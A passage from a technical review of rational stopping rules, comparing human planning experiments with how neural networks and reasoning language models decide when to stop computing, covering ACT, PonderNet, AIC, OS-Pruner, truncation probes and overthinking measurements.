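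With one sample, the agent is right 66.7 percent of the time on average. Three samples raise this to 70 percent, five to 71.4 percent, and unlimited samples would raise it only to 75 percent. The first sample adds 16.7 percentage points to a blind guess, and the next two together add 3.3.

If an agent faces many such choices in a row and wants as many correct answers per hour as possible, one sample is best when the rest of each decision takes between 3 and 39 times as long as a sample. Below that range guessing is better, and above it three samples are better than one.

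This calculation assumes how long a sample takes and doesn't measure how many samples anyone draws. A person who always considers one possibility out of habit would look the same as an optimal agent inside that range. To tell them apart, an experimenter could lengthen the wait between decisions until three samples become worthwhile. Doubling the reward for every answer wouldn't help, because it would also double the value of the time that extra samples take.

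### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

The main criticism of resource-rational analysis, made in commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, is that almost any behaviour is optimal if the researcher can choose the costs and limits freely. Taken literally, this is easy to prove. If every strategy has an expected utility between 0 and 1, the researcher can assign a cost of 0 to the strategy a person uses and a cost of 1 to every other strategy. No other strategy can then do better once costs are subtracted, however foolish the person's strategy is.

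Nobody proposes costs like these, but a researcher following the fifth step of the method could approach them one revision at a time. When people in the third click experiment showed a preference for forward order, the experimenters added that preference to the model, which improved its predictions considerably. They had a plausible reason, since it is usually easier to work out what an action leads to than what could have led to a given result. A determined researcher could probably find a reason for most other departures from the model too.

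*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reports that a Qwen language model avoided a process of elimination on problems where each clue rules out little. It calls this resource-optimal if keeping track of the remaining possibilities takes more effort than checking them one by one. But it infers that effort from the behaviour the effort is supposed to explain.

Defenders of the method can reply that a researcher doesn't have to treat the costs as free parameters. Even if the researcher requires only that every step have the same cost, some behaviour can't be justified. For example, no cost per step made stopping at 4,000 tokens every time the best choice for the invented model. Setting the cost in advance makes the test stricter. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* describes a version of the click task in which participants pay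 a fee for every click, so the number of clicks itself can be wrong. Clicking also takes time and effort, so someone who clicks less than the fee alone would justify may find it tiresome. Clicking more than the fee alone would justify is harder to defend, unless the person enjoys clicking.

Adding a preference for forward order to the model should also yield a new prediction. If the preference has limited strength, people should break forward order when they have enough to gain. In the fourth click experiment, 93 participants planned road trips and looked up hotel prices by typing in city names. They broke forward order in 7.2 percent of look-ups, and more often when doing so was more valuable, which a rigid habit wouldn't have produced. Without the added preference, though, a simple heuristic predicted people's behavior better than the optimal model did.

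The comparison also depends on which heuristics the optimal model is tested against. In the click experiments, the heuristics originally evaluated routes only by their average value. When the experimenters added stopping rules that accounted for the full range of possible amounts, the heuristics' predictions improved substantially, and the optimal model led in six environments instead of seven. A better heuristic might reduce that number further. The optimal model still has the advantage of deriving the right search order from the environment, whereas someone has to choose the order for a heuristic.

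### Designs that carry over to machines

An evaluator of a reasoning model can control the penalty for computation more precisely than any of these experimenters could, because the score can deduct a set amount per token and the evaluator can count the tokens exactly. Stating the deduction in the prompt serves the same purpose as telling participants the fee for a click.

The evaluator could copy the split into even and odd choices just as easily. They could estimate the model's implied price on half of the questions, then double the stated price and predict, without refitting, where the model should stop on the other half. Unlike a person, a model can also answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so the evaluator can measure its average behaviour at each price.

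The test should use questions on which rival stopping rules disagree. For example, if a model is only 60 percent sure but further thought can't help, a rule that waits for 90 percent confidence should keep it thinking, while one based on the value of computation should stop it. The two rules should also disagree when the model is 90 percent sure but a quick check would catch most of the remaining errors. The rival rules should have as many adjustable parameters as the optimal model, fitted to the same data.

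In the chess results, weak players went wrong mainly when time was short, and practice probably explains part of the strong players' advantage. A test of a model should therefore include token penalties both like and unlike those used in training.

Finally, the evaluator should report the value lost along with any difference in behaviour. People's preference for forward order was easy to see but lost them almost no points, while the weak players' extra seconds reduced their chances of winning. A model that writes twice as many tokens as the best rule would may lose very little or a lot, depending on the penalty for each token.

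## What stopping rule each training method rewards

A trained system may stop at the wrong point because training failed to find the best policy for its objective, or because the best policy for that objective itself stops at the wrong point. Since the objective is a formula, an evaluator can check for the second cause before running the system by working out which halting policy would score highest and comparing it with the rule based on the value of computation (VOC). Where the two differ, better training on the same objective will not remove the deviation.

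### Penalties on thinking time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks that could repeat a step of computation before producing an output. After each step, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. The halting numbers serve as the weights, except that the last step gets whatever is left over, so that the weights add up to one. For a single input, training minimizes

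$$L + \tau\,(N + R),$$

where $L$ is the prediction error of the averaged output, $N$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the weight of the last step and $\tau$ is a time penalty. Without the penalty, Graves notes, a network would tend to continue for as long as it could.

The VOC rule assumes that an agent acts on its latest beliefs, but here the earlier, less informed outputs remain in the average. The penalty also isn't proportional to the amount of computation. A network that stops after one step has $N = 1$ and $R = 1$, so its penalty is $2\tau$. If it takes a second step and gives that step's output a weight of 0.05, the penalty rises only to $2.05\tau$.

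Graves also reports that when the penalty depended on the expected number of steps, with each halting number treated as a probability of stopping, some networks ran for a long time with almost no penalty. As an invented example, suppose the halting number is 0.98 at the first step, 0 at the next 48 and 0.02 at the fiftieth. The halting numbers don't add up to 0.99 until step 50, so the network performs all 50 steps. But the expected number of steps is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 1$. The last output has a tiny weight in the average, but the network can make that output so large that it still determines the result. An evaluator should therefore count the steps a system performs rather than rely on its training penalty.

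Graves chose the time penalty $\tau$ by hand and found the networks quite sensitive to it. In one task, a network had to tell whether a list of numbers contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks limited to one step were wrong almost 40 percent of the time. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. At low penalties the number of steps varied widely, so networks with similar accuracy could have very different halting policies. The price of computation provides a common unit for time and error, money, which Graves suggests would allow a more principled choice of $\tau$.

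PonderNet, from 2021, replaced the averaged output with a real choice of stopping point. As Salla and Stepputtis describe it, training minimizes the expected prediction loss plus a penalty for departing from a geometric distribution of stopping times, which is what results from stopping with the same probability at every step. In symbols, the loss is

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g).$$

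Here $p_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$, $L_n$ is the prediction loss at that step, $g$ is the geometric distribution, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes $p$ towards $g$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $g$.

If training could set the stopping probabilities freely for each input, the loss would be lowest at $p_n \propto g_n e^{-L_n/\beta}$. Suppose $g$ stops with a probability of 0.2 at each step, for an average of five steps. On an input that the network solves at the first step, $L_n$ is the same at every step, so the best $p$ is $g$. The ideal network would take an average of five steps where the VOC rule takes one, however small $\beta$ is. The penalty adds a constant amount per step ($0.22\beta$ in this example), but it also rewards randomness in the stopping time, which the VOC rule does not.

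### When continuing is free

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network for puzzles such as Sudoku. It works in segments and can stop after any of them, up to a maximum number. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes how it learns when to stop. After each segment, the network estimates the value of halting and the value of continuing, and halts if the first is higher. Halting earns a reward of 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns no reward itself and leads to the next segment, where the network chooses again. The target for the value of continuing is therefore the higher of the two values after the next segment.

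This reward doesn't penalize segments, so its optimum solves the fixed-budget problem, not the one that penalizes computation. Es'kin and Smorkalov call the resulting decisions near-optimal, but that can be true only if there is no penalty for using segments up to the maximum.

Such a network may still stop early. More computation might make its answers worse, in which case halting is the better choice. Or its answer may have settled, so that halting and continuing have the same true value and small errors in the estimates decide whether it halts. Training never penalized computation in this model, so a penalty can't explain why it stops soon after the answer settles, even if it seems to be weighing computation against accuracy.

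A later network, the Tiny Recursive Model, does not estimate the value of continuing, because doing so required running the network a second time after each segment. It learns only the probability that its current answer is correct. In the training code that Es'kin and Smorkalov give, it stops when this probability exceeds one half, which makes it a satisficer with an aspiration level of 50 percent. If it estimates that probability at 60 percent and one more segment would solve the puzzle, it stops, whereas the older model's optimal rule would continue.

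A language model trained only on whether its final answer is correct can also keep generating tokens up to its limit without penalty, apart from any length bias that the reinforcement learning algorithm introduces.

### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues designed a reward for language models with the VOC in mind. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a reasoning trace $z$ of $\ell$ tokens earns

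$$\log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - 0.1 \log \ell,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the log probability of the correct answer, and the last is the cost. The model generates four traces for each question. De Sabbata and colleagues keep the one with the highest reward among those that reach the correct answer, fine-tune the original model on the traces they kept, and repeat the process.

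The gain term uses logarithmic loss, so on average it measures information gain rather than the improvement in the decision. A trace that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 has a gain of 0.41, even though a model that always gives its most probable answer would have answered correctly without the trace. Graves's networks had the same bias because they were also trained with logarithmic loss.

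The reward penalizes each additional token less than the one before, although the compute per token doesn't fall in this way. With a weight of 0.1, the marginal penalty is $0.1/\ell$, or 0.001 per token at 100 tokens and 0.0001 at 1,000. Suppose more thinking would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99, a gain of 0.095 in log probability. That gain justifies making the trace up to 2.6 times as long, which allows 159 extra tokens for a trace of 100 but almost 1,600 for a trace of 1,000. A model that followed this reward perfectly would therefore need a larger gain to justify an extra token early in a trace than late in one. De Sabbata and colleagues found that a linear penalty also worked adequately, but they preferred the logarithm because it balanced gain and penalty better when lengths varied widely.

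The experiments tested three small models on science questions, common-sense questions, school mathematics and logic. Models trained with a length penalty generated 36 to 37 percent fewer tokens than the same models prompted with worked examples, and 20 to 27 percent fewer than models trained by the same kind of repeated fine-tuning without the penalty. Mistral-7B, for instance, averaged 114 tokens, compared with 183 with prompting and 157 with fine-tuning without the penalty. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

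Training shortened the traces, but a model could shorten every trace by the same fraction without judging which ones were worth shortening. De Sabbata and colleagues checked for this by separating questions that one of the models could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The trained models used fewer tokens on the easier questions, but so did the models that had only seen worked examples. The experimenters had chosen those examples to match the length of the reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

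The reward also compares only complete traces. If all four contain the same useless final check, training can't reward leaving it out and doesn't test what the model would have answered before it.

### Training on the stopping problem itself

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, supply the missing comparison. They had existing reasoning models write full traces for a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, cut each trace after every paragraph and made the model answer at each cut. Stopping after paragraph $i$ earns

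$$r_i = A_i - \lambda L_i,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the answer at that point is correct and 0 otherwise, $L_i$ is the number of tokens so far and $\lambda$ is the price per token. A small added component reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping. Training maximizes the average of $r_i$ over the stopping points that these probabilities produce. The reasoning model itself doesn't change.

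The training procedure uses information about which answers were correct, as a hindsight oracle does, but the added component's only input is the trace so far. Its best policy, averaged over many traces, is therefore the dynamic VOC rule for that model, with paragraphs as the steps and computation penalized at rate $\lambda$.

These methods still differ from the ideal in some ways. Each component is trained for a single penalty on computation, so a user who wants a different penalty needs another component. Ehab and colleagues also removed training traces that hadn't ended within 15,000 tokens, probably including some where stopping early would have saved the most computation.

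Even with the right objective, training from scratch got stuck on a policy that almost never stopped when $\lambda$ was low. Ehab and colleagues solved this by starting with a higher $\lambda$ and lowering it in stages. A formula in Salla and Stepputtis suggests one reason training got stuck. When a standard output unit produces a stopping probability $h$, its training signal contains the factor $h(1-h)$. If $h$ is close to zero, the signal is weak even when stopping would be much better.

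The benefit of the added component depends on how heavily tokens are penalized. The table shows averages over three sets of mathematics problems. Its last column divides the loss in accuracy by the number of tokens saved, in thousands. The shorter traces have a higher net value when the penalty per thousand tokens is above this figure.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Worthwhile above this price per thousand tokens |
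|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.4 → 71.1 | 4,823 → 3,671 | 0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.4 → 82.7 | 2,468 → 2,189 | 0.061 |
| DRPO-7B | 73.8 → 71.2 | 1,951 → 1,045 | 0.029 |

DRPO-7B is a version of the first model that other researchers had already trained to write shorter traces. For the first model, stopping early is worthwhile at almost any realistic penalty per token. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is worthwhile only if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than six percentage points of accuracy. Ehab and colleagues chose which policies to report using a score that weighs relative changes in length and accuracy, so these figures don't show how close any policy came to the best net value under the token penalty used to train it.

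### Why confidence in the answer isn't enough

Most earlier methods for stopping language models early estimate how likely the current answer is to be correct, or how settled it is, and stop when the estimate passes a threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best threshold on correctness can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal rule, even when the probability of a correct answer is known exactly.

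This example uses the same idea as their proof. A correct answer earns one point, and every thousand tokens used deducts 0.1 points. In half of all traces, the model has found a sound method and will certainly answer correctly if it uses another 1,000 tokens to finish the calculation. In the other half, it is repeating itself, and another 10,000 tokens would not improve its answer. In both cases, the current answer has a 20 percent chance of being right.

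| Policy | Promising trace | Stuck trace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in both cases | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Continue in both cases | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| VOC rule | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A threshold rule has to treat the two cases alike because their probabilities are the same. The best it can do is stop in both and earn 0.20 points, while the VOC rule earns 0.55. If the current answer had only a 2 percent chance of being right, the best threshold rule would earn 0.02 and the VOC rule 0.46, or 23 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. The theorem is about this ratio, but the loss in points never exceeds 0.45 in this example.

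The theorem also doesn't show how often such cases occur. A threshold works well when current confidence is a good guide to the benefit of further thinking, and in some problems the optimal rule is itself a threshold. Ehab and colleagues compared their component with one of the same design trained only to predict whether the current answer was correct. On the DeepSeek model, theirs used fewer tokens (3,671 against 4,272) with slightly higher accuracy (71.1 against 70.8 percent). On GPT-OSS-20B, it used 228 fewer tokens but was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, so the better choice depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save tokens. They tried thresholds only from 0.7 to 0.9, and the best one may lie outside that range.

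### Learning to act and to stop together

OS-Pruner adds a stopping rule to a model that is already trained. Salla and Stepputtis's method, Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC), instead trains small networks to act and to decide when to stop during the same training run. AIC is therefore a closer test of whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces the VOC rule. Training treats the number of refinements (at most eight) and the action that follows them as a single choice. If the agent refines twice, acts and does better than expected, training makes it more likely to continue after the first refinement, stop after the second and take that action.

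The loss also includes a penalty of 0.01 times the expected number of refinements divided by eight, which is 0.00125 per refinement. An ideal agent that knew the expected return $W_d$ from acting after $d$ refinements would choose the $d$ that maximizes $W_d - 0.00125d$.

Salla and Stepputtis caution that their training loss is not equivalent to this ideal problem, partly because the penalty applies separately to each situation the agent meets. Suppose a robot arm stops computing too soon, grips a cube badly and then needs many refinements to recover. The ideal problem counts those later refinements against the decision to stop early, but the training penalty doesn't.

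The agent also stops differently in testing, where it applies a threshold of one half to the probability of stopping instead of stopping at random as it does in training. If that probability is 0.4 after each of the first two refinements and the maximum is three, the agent averages 1.96 refinements in training but always uses three in testing.

The experimenters tested AIC on twelve tasks, including robot control, mazes and a language task. It used 3.3 of the eight refinements on average. Compared with the best policy that used a fixed number of refinements, it earned a higher average reward on seven tasks, tied on one and earned less on four. On two of those four, the best fixed policy always stopped after one refinement, so AIC used more computation and earned less. On a third, a grid world called FourRooms, AIC earned less than fixed policies with the same average computation at all 20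 combinations of loss weights they tried.

A reference policy shows how much higher the same networks could have scored with better stopping. It ran AIC's trained network but used privileged information, mostly from the simulator, to choose the number of refinements. For example, it used whether a cube was slipping from the gripper. In the main version of AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, the fixed policy scored 0.502, AIC 0.521 and the reference policy 0.737, so AIC closed 8 percent of the gap between the fixed and reference policies. On the other tasks where AIC beat the fixed policy, it closed between 1 and 18 percent. Some of this gap may be unavoidable because the agent may not have access to the reference policy's information. The reference policy's score isn't an upper limit, though, because the policy relies on hand-made indicators of difficulty.

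Some of AIC's improvement had little to do with stopping. AIC closed 18 percent of the gap on a task where a robot stacks cubes despite occasional slips. When Salla and Stepputtis switched parts of the method on and off for this task, adaptive stopping changed the reward by 0.002. Training the network to predict its return after every refinement, which improves its internal representation, changed the reward by 0.031.

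### The same reward from a different rule

Salla and Stepputtis also trained networks whose halting head learned only to detect convergence. The head predicted whether the next refinement would leave the action probabilities almost unchanged, and the network stopped if so. Neither the reward nor a penalty for computation affected what this head learned.

It did almost as well as AIC. In AntMaze it scored 0.5208 to AIC's 0.5209, and on PickCube, where a robot arm picks up a cube, 0.4907 to 0.4926. Networks trained with a version of Graves's method scored 0.5200 and 0.4910. Salla and Stepputtis compared the rewards of all three methods on seven tasks, and AIC beat both others by more than two standard errors only on StackCube.

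A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a system follows the VOC rule. A convergence detector keeps computing while the action switches between two equally good options, whereas the VOC rule would stop. Like the first-drop rule, it can also miss a delayed gain, because it stops when the next refinement changes nothing.

The two rules can earn similar rewards if actions usually stop changing at about the time they stop improving, which is probably common in these tasks. The reward is then weak evidence of which rule the system learned. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs cases in which the action changes without improving, or a change in the penalty for computation, to which a convergence detector wouldn't respond.

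AIC averaged 3.3 refinements over the twelve tasks, compared with 4.2 for the convergence detector. AIC's penalty for computation could explain the difference, but the detector used a single fixed definition of "almost unchanged", and a looser one would make it stop sooner. Without a comparison to a looser detector, the difference doesn't show that AIC learned to weigh the benefits of refinement against the penalty.

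The network's value predictions can't reliably show what another refinement is worth. Suppose acting after one refinement always earns 0, acting after two always earns 1, and the agent uses two refinements 70 percent of the time. Both value predictors learn from what the agent earned, which averages 0.7, so both predict 0.7. The difference between them is zero, so an evaluator who took it as the network's estimate of the VOC would conclude that the second refinement was useless, even though it is worth a full point.

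### Whether the extra steps go where they help

In a more direct test, Salla and Stepputtis took the quarter or so of decisions in which AIC used the most refinements and forced it to act after one. This lowered the reward by an average of 0.089 on the nine tasks where AIC had beaten the fixed policy with the same maximum number of refinements. Shortening the same number of randomly chosen decisions lowered it by 0.043.

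This comparison is unfair because shortening a long decision removes more computation than shortening a random one. On PickCube, the cuts removed 4.8 refinements per long decision and 2.5 per random decision. In a fairer version, Salla and Stepputtis shortened random decisions until they had removed the same total number of refinements. The random cuts then lowered the reward by 0.078, and the average difference between the two kinds of cut fell from 0.046 to 0.012. Shortening long decisions still did clearly more harm on seven tasks, but there was almost no difference on four.

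AIC's refinements therefore help somewhat more where it uses more of them, which good average reward alone couldn't establish. But uneven training could also explain this, without good judgment about when to stop. The network has a separate output for acting after each number of refinements, and training directly updates only the one it uses. If the network always uses many refinements in some situation, its output after one refinement gets little training there. Forcing the network to use that output will then do harm, even if a differently trained network could have acted well that early. On FourRooms, the targeted cuts also did more harm than the matched random ones, yet a fixed policy beat AIC on that task. Salla and Stepputtis didn't run the test on the convergence detector, so it can't show which kind of training produces this pattern.

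A further experiment on PickCube varied how many refinements AIC made before acting. The next table shows the average change in the remaining return when AIC made two more refinements past its usual stopping point, and when it acted after a single refinement. The last two columns give the lower and upper limits of the implied penalty per refinement, calculated from these changes.

| Phase | Average refinements | Two more refinements | Only one refinement | Price must be above | Price must be below |
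|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the cube | 1.8 | +0.005 | −0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Grasping | 5.7 | +0.046 | −0.061 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Lifting | 4.9 | +0.038 | −0.047 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Steadying or recovering | 6.2 | +0.053 | −0.069 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

AIC computes longest in the phases where computation helps most, as the VOC rule requires. While the arm approaches the cube, a computation penalty between 0.0025 and 0.005 would justify AIC's average behaviour. No penalty would justify it in the other three phases, because the lower limit on the penalty is above the upper limit. With a penalty in the approach phase's range, AIC stops too soon in the other three.

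This calculation uses averages without error margins and doesn't count any effect on how much the agent thinks in later decisions. The simulator supplied the phase labels, and the agent may not always be able to tell which phase it is in. It could still follow a simple rule, such as refining twice more whenever it has refined five times, and an evaluator could test whether the rule raises the net value.

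## When reasoning models stop on a single question

Salla and Stepputtis could measure the value of extra refinements because they could make their networks act early or late. The same experiment works on a reasoning model, because an evaluator can end its reasoning trace at any point and make it answer. When the model has a single question and no others share the budget, the evaluator can set a penalty for further computation and check whether the model stopped where it should have.

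Researchers suspected early on that reasoning models think too long. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that models kept reasoning after they had reached a solution, particularly on simple problems (cited in Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*). The sum in the title is an extreme case, since more reasoning cannot improve the answer. Researchers now call this overthinking, a term that covers both tokens that leave the answer unchanged and tokens that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Only the second kind reduces accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure lost accuracy and wasted tokens separately.

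### The truncation probe

Cutting a trace at a chosen point and making the model answer there is called a truncation probe. A full measurement has six steps:

1. Sample several traces for each question and let the model end them itself.
2. Cut each trace at set points, for example every 512 tokens.
3. At each cut, insert the closing tag and a request for the final answer.
4. Generate several answers and record the share that are correct.
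5. Count every token that a stopping rule would use, including any it needs for probing.
6. Subtract the price of those tokens, and compare the net value at each cut with the net value where the model stopped by itself.

An evaluator needs more than one trace per question because a model can behave very differently on two attempts at the same problem. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and measured what share of the tokens came after the most accurate cut. This share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces by the same model on the same question. The evaluator also has to exclude traces that ended only because they reached the token limit.

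The spacing of the cuts affects what the evaluator can see. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied two small DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They counted traces that had the right answer early but a wrong one at the end. With cuts every 512 tokens, they found nine such traces among 262 from the 7B model. With cuts every 1,024 tokens, they found three.

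Forcing an answer can also disturb what it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues cut 160 traces and inserted the closing tag without asking for a final answer. In 69 percent of cases the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens, and it tended to resume its reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, searched forced answers for stray thinking tags and words such as "wait" and "hmm". They found these after nearly half of the early stops with Qwen3.5-4B, but almost never with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, noticed that models write longer final answers when their thinking is cut short, which makes up for some of the missing reasoning. An evaluator who counts only the tokens before the cut would therefore overstate the efficiency of short traces.

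Guan and colleagues estimated the accuracy at each cut from 16 generated answers, so the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50 percent.

The evaluator's probes count against a stopping rule that depends on them, but not against the model, which would have run without them. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that takes a majority vote over the answers at eight cuts. With the 1.5B model, the rule used 3,087 tokens on average, more than the 2,808 the model used when run to the end, and its accuracy was lower (71.8 against 77.3 percent).

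### Why the hindsight oracle is too strict

An evaluator needs a reference policy to measure how much a model loses. Many researchers use a hindsight oracle. The oracle in Nguyen and colleagues' audit of early-stopping methods gives each question the smallest token budget at which the model happened to answer correctly.

Suppose a model can stop after 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, and at each point its answer is right half the time, independently of the other answer. The oracle fails only if both answers are wrong, so it scores 75 percent. No rule without a way to check answers can beat 50 percent. Even a rule that sees both answers has to guess when exactly one is right, so it succeeds in the quarter of cases where both are right and in half of the cases where only one is. Since the extra tokens don't improve accuracy, the best policy is to stop after 1,000. An evaluator who compares this policy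 with the oracle will still report a loss of 25 points. With four such stopping points, the oracle would score 94 percent and the reported loss would be 44 points.

A model can reach the oracle's score if a checker exists. For example, a programmer with a complete set of tests can stop the model at the first program that passes.

Generating many answers at each cut reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Guan and colleagues compare a model's final accuracy with the highest accuracy they measured anywhere in the trace. Suppose the true accuracy is 50 percent at each of 32 cuts, which is about the number in an average-length trace in their experiments. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest of the 32 estimates will average about 75 percent. The model will seem to have lost 25 points, even though its true accuracy never changed. The bias is largest on questions where the model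 is unsure and nearly disappears when the true accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent.

This helps explain some very large reported losses. In the audit, R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54.0 percent of questions correctly with full reasoning on two tests of factual accuracy, while the oracle got 73.0 percent. One test has only two possible answers per question and the other is multiple choice, so a model that guesses afresh at each budget will soon give the right one. The gap was smaller on mathematics and science questions, where gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4 percent and the oracle 89.4 percent. Nguyen and colleagues caution that such gaps depend on the budgets and answers they sampled.

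They rank methods by a score that multiplies the share of the oracle's accuracy gain that a method achieves by the ratio of the oracle's token use to the method's. A method that loses half of its gain can therefore keep its score by halving its tokens. This sets a trade-off between accuracy and tokens that no user chose. Subtracting a stated penalty per token from accuracy makes the trade-off explicit.

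Guan and colleagues use their measurements to draw oracle frontiers, which give the highest accuracy possible at each average number of tokens, for three kinds of control: choosing beforehand whether to reason at all, setting a token limit for each question, and stopping each trace separately. Stopping each trace separately has the highest frontier, and choosing whether to reason has the lowest. This order follows from the definitions, because a limit of zero or a very high limit reproduces the choice of whether to reason, and stopping each trace separately can reproduce any limit. The published methods they tested all fell below the frontiers for their kinds of control, but the frontiers use the answer key, so no real rule could close the whole gap.

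A fairer baseline is a fitted stopping rule, such as the component OS-Pruner adds, that uses only the question, the trace so far and the penalty on computation.

### A hidden stopping signal

Huang and colleagues claim that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time at random, according to the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues instead ran a search that keeps several partial traces. At every token, the search extends each trace with the most likely continuations, then keeps the traces with the highest average log probability over their whole length. The search ends when one of these traces produces the closing tag.

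They tried this on 100 questions from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems, with a 7B DeepSeek model. A search that kept four partial traces got 92 percent right with an average response of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84 percent and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. In the wider searches, the closing tag consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared.

This is weaker evidence about stopping than it seems, because the search also changes what the model writes before it stops. The search may find shorter and better arguments, and a model naturally stops when its argument is finished. The 2,609 tokens also cover only the returned response, while the search had to extend four traces. If all generated tokens were penalized, the search would probably do worse than ordinary sampling.

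Researchers can isolate the stopping signal by recording how likely the closing tag is at each point in an unaltered trace. Wei and colleagues found that the tag's rank among possible next tokens rises quickly as a model approaches its first complete answer, but the tag usually ranks first only after several more rounds of reasoning. They used this finding to build stopping rules, such as stopping when the tag enters the top five. They report that the rules reduced token use by more than 30 percent on average and kept accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

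The tag's probability seems to carry less information about whether an answer will last. Brown and colleagues compared points equally far into different reasoning traces, at which Qwen3-4B had a correct answer. The original model's closing-tag score predicted little better than chance whether that answer would remain correct. After they trained the model to stop when its answers had settled, the score did predict this. The original model may have had this information without using it to decide when to stop, or the training may have added it. In either case, "implicitly know" is too strong a description of what the original model's closing-tag score shows. A signal that an argument is complete also differs from a value of computation, which would change with the price of tokens and the value of a right answer.

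### The answer now and the answer at the end

Zhou and colleagues separate two probabilities that earlier work often confused. The commitment, $\pi_t$, is the probability that the model's answer is correct if it is stopped at step $t$. The verdict, $\Phi_t$, is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues until it stops by itself or reaches the token limit. Stopping at step $t$ gives higher accuracy than continuing if and only if the commitment is larger than the verdict.

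The chance that a trace will end with a correct answer is not enough to decide whether to stop it. The decision also depends on how likely the answer is to be correct if the trace stops now. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two traces each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly if they continue. If stopped now, the first would be right 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent, so stopping raises the first trace's accuracy by 25 points and lowers the second's by the same amount. Monitoring tools are commonly trained by labeling each point in a trace with the share of continuations that end correctly, which estimates only the chance of a correct answer if the trace continues.

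Watching the verdict over time doesn't help either. If the verdict is an exact forecast, it already accounts for everything likely to happen later in the trace. It is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present one. If a model is about to abandon a right answer, an exact verdict is already low and isn't expected to fall further.

The commitment can change predictably. Its drift $b_t$ is the change expected over the next step, given everything generated so far. Zhou and colleagues prove that

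$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,b_t + b_{t+1} + b_{t+2} + \cdots\big],$$

where the sum runs to the end of the trace and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the ways the trace could continue after step $t$. The proof is short. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the commitment and the verdict are equal. The verdict doesn't change on average, so the commitment has to cover the whole distance between them. If the commitment is 0.75 and the verdict 0.50, the drift over the rest of the trace must add up to −0.25 on average. An experimenter can therefore measure the expected effect of all remaining thought without modelling any of it, by comparing the answer at a cut with the results of fresh continuations from the same cut.

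With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token and $K$ tokens still to come, the value of letting the model finish is $\Phi_t - \pi_t - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$. This is at most the dynamic VOC, which also allows for stopping before the end. Suppose a model is 60 percent likely to be right now, will be 80 percent likely after another 500 tokens, and will then generate 5,000 more tokens without improving (invented figures). At a penalty of 0.05 points per thousand tokens, letting it finish has a value of 0.20 − 0.275 = −0.075, while stopping it after 500 tokens has a value of 0.20 − 0.025 = 0.175. A positive value for finishing is therefore enough reason to continue, but a negative value doesn't prove that the model should stop at once.

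Zhou and colleagues also showed that a model's forced answer can differ from the one it reaches if it continues. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2 percent of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without the false hint (94.4 percent). After the false hint, continuing therefore raised accuracy by about 61 percentage points. Truncation probes can mislead for this reason, because a forced answer can reflect the last sentence before the cut more than the earlier reasoning.

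### Why accuracy falls among long traces

Some researchers have reported that accuracy falls when models think for a long time. They usually plot accuracy at each length among the traces still running at that length. But traces on easy questions tend to finish early with right answers, which leaves the harder questions. If three of four running traces have right answers and two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed.

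Zhou and colleagues separate this effect from real changes in the answers. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the forced answer at length $T$ is correct and 0 if not, let $\tau$ be the length at which a trace ends, and let $M(T)$ be the accuracy among traces with $\tau \ge T$. For a later length $T'$,

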